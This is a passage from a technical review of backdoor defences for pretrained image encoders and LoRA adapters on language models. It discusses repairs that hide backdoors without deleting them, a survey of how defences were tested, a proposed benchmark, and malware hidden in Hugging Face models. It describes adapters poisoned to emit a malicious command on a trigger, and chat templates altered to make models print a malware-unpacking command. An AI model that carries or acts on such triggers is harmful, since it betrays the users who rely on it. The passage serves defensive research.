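MARTINI, which relies on reconstructing the trigger, lowered accuracy by 30 points and didn't weaken the backdoor at all. The comparison with the other rows may be unfair, though, because MARTINI may have been tested on an openly active backdoor that was stronger than the one in the other tests. Jin and colleagues describe the starting point as a fine-tuned classifier, but its accuracy (92.21%) and attack success rate (99.51%) are identical to those of the poisoned model before the hiding step.

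DeDe, the filter that rebuilds each image from its features, was no better. On the ResNet-50, it rejected 79% of clean images, and the trigger worked on 96% of the triggered images DeDe let through.

CLIP-Inspector was the exception, flagging all five backdoored CLIP classifiers. After its repair, accuracy was 95.07% and the attack success rate was 2.15%. Parking lots, the attack's target class, would make up about 2.2% of a balanced test set with 45 classes, so the backdoor left no visible trace in this result. The method only works on CLIP, and Jin and colleagues had to adapt it from prompt tuning to full fine-tuning. They don't report a false alarm rate for this version. They also don't report fine-tuning the repaired classifiers again, a step that undid much of the benefit of Fine-Pruning and MIMIC.

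### What this means for a small budget

Jin and colleagues did not test T-Core, or what happens when a user trains only the head. The backdoor might then stay dormant because the encoder is frozen, or the features might still contain a weak response to the trigger that the new head learns to use.

The closest evidence is a single run with LoRA. The user adapted a ResNet18 from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the house-number dataset, and trained only 2.54% of the weights. The attack succeeded on 54.98% of images, about the same as the 54.10% average after full fine-tuning, and accuracy was 96.21%. Both rates again include images of the target digit, so they overstate the trigger's effect. In this run a small update was enough to activate a dormant backdoor, although Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's updates are often too weak to outweigh an active one.

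T-Core also retrains part of the encoder, so it could activate such a backdoor, and its channel filtering might not remove it. The better the poisoned encoder had learned the user's task before release, the more often the attack worked after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the ordinary task, and T-Core's mask tends to keep shared channels. This is only a prediction, and resetting channels could also damage the backdoor enough to stop it.

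The attack depends on the attacker guessing the user's task well, including what the images look like. When the attacker prepared for SVHN and the user fine-tuned on SVHN, the trigger switched 45% of the images from other classes to the target digit. When the user instead fine-tuned on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting, it switched only 0.04%. A milder mismatch mattered much less. An attacker who prepared with RESISC, a set of aerial images, still succeeded on 87% of images from other classes when the user had a different aerial set, UC Merced.

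The user's data can also erase the backdoor by accident. In one set of tests on RESISC, the attack success rate fell to zero when the user's data included correctly labelled clean copies of all 919 images the attacker had poisoned. With a quarter of them, it averaged 47% and varied widely between runs. A user can't count on having the same images as the attacker, but the result suggests that the planted backdoor causes most of the effect. As with the adaptive test of T-Core, the paper reports no test of the trigger on an encoder that was never poisoned. However, if the trigger alone could fool any fine-tuned ResNet-50, clean copies of the attacker's images should not have stopped it.

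### Hiding a backdoor and deleting it

A repair can lower the attack success rate either by deleting what the model learned about the trigger or by only stopping that knowledge from affecting the output. Both give a rate near zero when first tested, but in the second case, the backdoor may return after more training.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* examines this difference in LoRA adapters for language models. The main tests used a rank-8 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. The attacker had trained the adapter on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones that taught it to answer with a malicious command when the trigger appeared.

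The repair adds short phrases to 12 clean prompts and records how the adapter's output shifts in each layer. If $u$ is the direction of the largest shift, written as a vector of length 1, the repair removes that direction from $B$, one of the adapter's two matrices:

$$B' = (I-uu^\top)B.$$

The repair took under five seconds and lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to zero on 1,000 test prompts. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" also worked as test phrases. The repair failed on another model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the attacker's trigger still worked every time. In that model's adapter, the backdoor seems to be spread across all eight available directions instead of concentrated in one.

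Even where the repair worked, the norm of the adapter's response to the trigger was still 58% of its original value. To test whether this mattered, the researchers merged the repaired adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five samples. After one pass, the attack succeeded on all 12 test prompts.

The five samples were themselves poisoned, with the trigger in the prompt and the malicious command in the answer, so the result is much less alarming. Anyone who can train a model on such samples can also put a backdoor into a clean model. The clean base model reached a success rate of 100% after two passes through the samples instead of one, so the hidden remains of the old backdoor save the attacker only one pass. In practice, the attacker would have to slip the samples into the user's later training data, which is ordinary dataset poisoning. Poison-then-Hide is the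 more realistic threat because its backdoor returns after training on clean data.

The five-sample test is more useful for measuring what remains of a backdoor after a repair. The table shows attack success rates in per cent and the average training loss on the five samples during the first pass. "Before" means after any repair but before this training.

| Starting point | Before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
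|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with $B$ set to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.266 |
| One direction removed from $B$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| LoRA-Patch | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.235 |
| Six directions removed from both matrices | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.981 |
| The same, with parts of a benign adapter added | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2.646 |
| Benign adapter, never poisoned | 0 | 0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |

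The first column is zero in every row, so the usual measurement can't tell these models apart, but the loss can. If the loss is averaged per token (a word or part of one), as is usual, the repaired model's loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.399}\approx 67\%$ for each token of the malicious answer, compared with $e^{-2.270}\approx 10\%$ for the clean base model. The repaired model therefore still gave the attacker's answer a high probability per token, even though it didn't produce that answer. Setting $B$ to zero, which certainly deletes the adapter's backdoor, gives almost the same loss as the clean model.

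A loss far below the clean model's is a sign that part of the backdoor remains. A loss above the clean model's means that the model's ordinary training makes the malicious answer harder to learn. This protection is useful, but it doesn't show that a repair deleted more of the backdoor, since the benign adapter had no backdoor to delete.

Deleting more directions could also remove much of the adapter's useful training, since removing six took away about two-thirds of $B$'s norm. Even the one-direction repair can damage a harmless adapter. When the researchers applied it to one that had learned to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, closer to the base model's style.

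Most figures in the table come from 12 prompts, so a success rate of 25% means three prompts. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three runs, the attack success rate for the repair with a benign adapter was 43% after two passes, compared with 25% in the table. The large gap in the loss is therefore better evidence of hidden traces of the backdoor than small differences between success rates.

For image classifiers, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed another measurement, the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares how three models respond to triggered images: the backdoored model $A$, the same model after a defence $D$, and a clean model $C$. In each layer $l$, it uses the channels that react most to the trigger in $A$. If $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ is the similarity between the responses of $D$ and $A$,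 and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between those of $C$ and $A$, the coefficient over $N$ layers is

$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the original backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. For example, if a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.9 in the defended model and 0.4 in the clean one, the layer's coefficient is $(0.9-0.4)/(1-0.4)\approx0.83$. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high after several defences had lowered the attack success rate almost to zero, and that slightly altered versions of the original triggers made the backdoors work again.

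A high coefficient alone is weaker evidence than a backdoor that returns. A repaired model inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, so the two may respond similarly for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A separately trained clean model would not share those similarities, and the formula would count this difference as part of the backdoor.

All these measurements are for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, because a user who downloads a suspect model has none of the required inputs. Every measurement needs the trigger, including the simplest check, which is to fine-tune on clean data and measure the attack success rate again. The coefficient also needs both comparison models, and the five-sample test also needs the attacker's answer and a clean base model.

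Zhang and colleagues had the triggers, but they report no such measurement for T-Core and no test after further training. Resetting a tenth of the encoder's channels deletes whatever those channels had learned about the trigger. The other nine-tenths keep their original weights, so any part of a backdoor in them could remain when the user next trains the model.

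## What surveys of defence papers and audits of public models add

Incomplete testing is common in research on backdoor defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews how defences were tested in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025 and reports more than 3,000 new experiments on 16 defences. The results show which of T-Core's gaps are common in the field and how much a defence's success can depend on the test. The evidence on whether attackers actually plant backdoors in encoders comes from audits of public model hubs such as Hugging Face.

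### What the papers tested

Of the 183 papers, 181 appeared at nine leading conferences on AI or computer security. Abad and colleagues added the other two, on STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many later papers use these defences for comparison. The list also includes T-Core, TSC, META-SIFT and RNP.

A typical paper tested its defence on three datasets and one to three types of network, against one to five attacks, and compared it with five or six rival defences. More than 73% of the papers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The survey's conclusion says that the 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with a typical count of three datasets.

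BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and few papers tried attacks that leave labels unchanged. Abad and colleagues date SIG, another popular attack, to 2021, but it appeared in 2019. They mistakenly cite a different paper, on detecting backdoors from a network's weights.

Many papers also left out basic measurements. About 5% reported running time, and few reported memory use. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy. Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a model with no backdoor.

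Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence, but by their own count 58% of the papers considered such an attacker. The count is better evidence than the introduction, though a paper with only one weak adaptive attack would presumably qualify.

### How the ranking of defences changes

Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They tested four networks: ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus, which leaves labels unchanged. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the whole dataset and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not restrict the defences to training a head.

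The table shows results for six defences. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network, then trains the original to match the copy's attention. Trap and Replace draws the backdoor into a small part of the network and replaces that part. Single figures are clean accuracy in per cent, and pairs are clean accuracy and attack success rate when 5% of the dataset is poisoned. All figures are averages over networks and attacks.

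| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META-SIFT | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3 | 53.3 / 17.9 | 14.7 | 14.4 / 11.0 |
| CBD | 44.1 | 46.4 / 13.2 | 31.2 | 30.5 / 58.9 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 0.1 | 15.5 / 97.7 |

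NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but useless on ImageNet-1K, while META-SIFT was useless on CIFAR-100 and the best on ImageNet-1K. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

NAD's 50% attack success rate on ImageNet-1K was probably not caused by a backdoor, because the rate was also 50% when no data was poisoned. An accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes is what a classifier gets by giving every image the same label. Its attack success rate is then 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. NAD's averages at the various poison rates were 42.9% and 50%, or 3/7 and 1/2, as one would expect if each run scored either 0% or 100%.

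META-SIFT may also have succeeded on ImageNet-1K because the networks started from public weights already trained on that dataset. Without a defence or any poison, the four networks averaged about 69% accuracy there, so META-SIFT lost no accuracy even though it trains on a selection of the images. Pretrained networks would have almost nothing left to learn, and a small clean set would be enough. The vision transformer's 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100 also suggests pretraining, since a transformer usually does much worse when it learns from 50,000 images alone. If the networks were pretrained, META-SIFT had the advantage of a clean pretrained encoder, which the user in the T-Core paper can't count on.

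The network and the trigger also affect the ranking. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an attack success rate of about 7% with DenseNet-121 and 51% with ViT-B/16. Incompatibility clustering, which sorts training images into groups before training, left BadNets with a 94% success rate, although BadNets is usually one of the easier attacks to defend against. When Zhang and colleagues tested input filters, SCALE-UP rejected 93% of BadNets images but only 20% of Blended ones, and more than a third of clean images in both tests.

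Abad and colleagues kept every defence at its default settings, so their experiments can't show how the ranking changes with tuning. They acknowledge that this probably understated several defences. To measure how well the defaults carry over to new datasets, they calculated a score from the attack success rates. For one combination of network, attack and poison rate, let $a_i$ be the attack success rate on dataset $i$ and $\bar a$ the average over $n$ datasets. The score is the average, over all combinations, of

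$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-\bar a|.$$

A low score means only that the rate barely changes between datasets, so a defence that leaves the rate at 95% everywhere gets the best possible score, zero. The three defences closest to zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB, which plants a second, harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace kept about 14% accuracy, I-BAU kept about 2% and PDB failed to produce a result.

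The ImageNet-1K results cover fewer attacks than the others. Narcissus and AdvDoor succeeded less than 2% of the time there without a defence. An attack that keeps labels unchanged can poison only images of the target class, which make up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. The averages also omit runs that failed or timed out, so the averages for two defences in the same column may cover different tests.

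Abad and colleagues also ran the defences ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100. The attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, while accuracy was mostly stable. Zhang and colleagues appear to report single runs of T-Core, so small differences between its attack success rates may be due to chance.

### Cheap repairs measured against the survey's advice

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. The table compares T-Core and other defences that suit transfer learning with six of their main points.

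| Recommended practice | The 183 papers | T-Core | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on difficult datasets | About 20% used ImageNet-1K | Four sets of small images and ten ImageNet classes | LMR: ImageNet; TSC: 100 ImageNet classes and CLIP; RoRA: sentence classification only |
| Include attacks that keep labels unchanged | Rare | Yes, SIG | RoRA: all poisoned examples kept their labels |
| Test an adaptive attacker | 58% | Yes, one attack on the choice of seeds | CLIP-Inspector: one attack designed to evade it |
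| Report the cost | About 5% gave running time | Time and memory for each stage | CLIP-Inspector: scanning time on an A100; RoRA: extra time per step; LMR: no running time |
| Test with nothing poisoned | Most did not discuss it | No test of the whole method | CLIP-Inspector: one false alarm in ten clean models |
| Release code | About 80% | No repository listed for T-Core itself | META-SIFT, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SSL-Distillation: public code |

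Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core on 12 attacks and five datasets and compared it with 14 other defences, which is more testing than a typical paper does. Their attacks are also varied, which Abad and colleagues consider more important than the number of tests.

The lack of a test in which no data is poisoned is a more serious gap, because the survey's experiments suggest that a defence can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. When none of the CIFAR-100 data was poisoned, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy without a defence, 68% after NAD and 40% after I-BAU.

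T-Core's timing figures are also incomplete. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting how long training takes without a defence on the same hardware. Zhang and colleagues report 18 minutes for T-Core but give no time for ordinary head-only training, so the time T-Core adds is unknown.

T-Core's code would help settle some of these questions. The paper's appendix lists repositories for the attacks and the competing defences, but for T-Core itself it includes only the few lines that apply the mask to a transformer. Anyone running the whole method would have to rebuild the rest from the description.

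### A benchmark for users with a small budget

A benchmark for small compute budgets should limit memory and time rather than the number of weights a method trains, because stored activations can fill a graphics card even when few weights are trained. A reasonable limit would be 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and two hours on one specified graphics card. Some of the survey's ImageNet-1K runs timed out after 24 hours or failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory, so these limits would rule out some published defences. Methods could use small batches and gradient checkpointing to reduce memory use. Full fine-tuning would also be allowed when it fits within the limits, and comparing its results with those of a partial method such as T-Core would show when the partial method is worth using.

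A ResNet18 and a ViT-Base would be enough to start with. The ResNet18 allows comparison with published results, and the ViT-Base is harder to retrain in full. Each should be tested on three tasks: one that resembles the pretraining data, one that looks quite different (such as traffic signs), and one with only 5,000 labelled images. T-Core's accuracy rose sharply on unfamiliar kinds of image and fell on small datasets, so an average over one kind of task would be misleading.

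Every method should be tested twice, once with no clean data and once with the same ten clean images per class. T-Core could use those images as seeds. In the test without clean data, I-BAU and similar methods could use images chosen by META-SIFT or T-Core.

The rivals should include some very simple methods:

- a new head trained only on the clean images
- a randomly chosen tenth of the encoder's channels, retrained with the head
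- a small network trained from scratch on the user's data
- META-SIFT followed by SSL-Distillation, as a rival for the whole task

Every method should get the same amount of tuning, for instance 20 trial settings. The organisers should tune on some attacks and test on others. Otherwise they could choose a method's stopping point by watching the attack success rate, which no real user can do.

Each method would face six conditions:

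1. nothing poisoned
2. a poisoned encoder
3. poisoned data with false labels
4. poisoned data with correct labels
5. the same trigger in both the encoder and the data
6. a dormant backdoor that clean fine-tuning activates

An attack should count only if it succeeds at least half the time without a defence. WaNet would often fail this test when the encoder is frozen. The organisers would measure the dormant backdoor's success after fine-tuning.

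The organisers should also test each trigger on a classifier built on a clean encoder and trained on clean data. Suppose the attack success rate on a repaired classifier is 6%. If the rate on a clean classifier of similar accuracy is 5%, little of the backdoor is left. If it is 0.2%, the repair did not remove all of the backdoor.

After every repair, the organisers would fine-tune the whole classifier on new clean images and measure the attack success rate again after one, five and 20 passes. They would do the same with a clean encoder for comparison. These measurements would reveal backdoors that return, as they did after Fine-Pruning.

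With two encoders, three tasks, six conditions and five repeats, each method needs 180 runs. At two hours per run, one method takes at most 15 days on one card, and ten methods take at most 150 days. Tuning, preparing the poisoned encoders and retesting would add to this time. For comparison, Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days.

This plan still doesn't test against an adaptive attacker, because no fixed set of triggers can represent someone who has studied a particular defence. A separate team should attack each method with full knowledge of how it works. For T-Core, the obvious targets are the channel filter and the rules that enlarge the trusted set.

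### Backdoors and malware on public model hubs

A limited search found no documented case of a backdoored encoder or adapter in use. The documented attacks on model hubs involve malicious code in model files, which runs on the user's computer and can steal passwords or let an attacker in, whereas a backdoor in the weights affects only the model's outputs.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which don't show that the malware ran. The largest campaign hid a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights in GGUF files, a common format for running language models at home. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*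 (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face has disabled the models, but one copy was still available on another site, Ollama.

The attacker also put something closer to a backdoor in these files' chat templates. Every GGUF file has a chat template, which sets how the software formats each prompt. The attacker altered the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the malware. This changes the model's answers but not its weights, and a user could undo it by replacing the template.

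Earlier reports describe similar malware. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) covers about 100 uploads with hidden actions that the security firm JFrog found. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker send commands to the user's computer. In such headlines, "backdoor" means access to a computer, not a trigger that a model has learned.

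ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports on a fake Llama model that had no weights and instead contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. One way to start the program was to load the model with an option that lets Python code from the repository run. Leaving that option off blocks this route. T-Core would not help, because the program runs before the software reads any weights. JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim.

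The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that backdoored encoders are rare. The hiding places Düzgün describes are all outside the weights, so finding five malicious models among 3.27 million gives no estimate of how many have backdoored weights. Users would also have trouble noticing such a backdoor in ordinary use. On the other hand, attackers may prefer malicious code because it can give them access to a computer at once. A backdoored encoder helps an attacker only if someone builds a useful classifier on it and the attacker can then show that classifier the trigger.

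Researchers can search a model's weights for backdoors in the laboratory. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained LoRA adapters for a language model with 1.5 billion weights to recognise malicious prompts. When 25 poisoned examples were added to 546 clean ones, the trigger worked every time and the adapter matched a clean adapter's 95.7% accuracy. Adding ten had no measurable effect.

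Lelle then tried to tell clean and poisoned adapters apart without running them, by measuring how much the size of the update varied between each adapter's parts. The measure separated them perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model, but on a related model with 7 billion weights its AUROC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

A second detector adds short phrases to prompts and checks for unusual changes in the answers. It worked on both models with the same threshold. Even when none of its phrases resembled the trigger, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters in the smaller model's test group, with no false alarms.

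That group had only 34 adapters, including the poisoned ones. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 34 clean adapters, its actual false alarm rate could be about 8%. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, and at that rate a scan would wrongly flag about 8,000 of every 100,000 clean ones. A useful scan of the whole hub would need a much larger set of adapters known to be clean, covering many base models.
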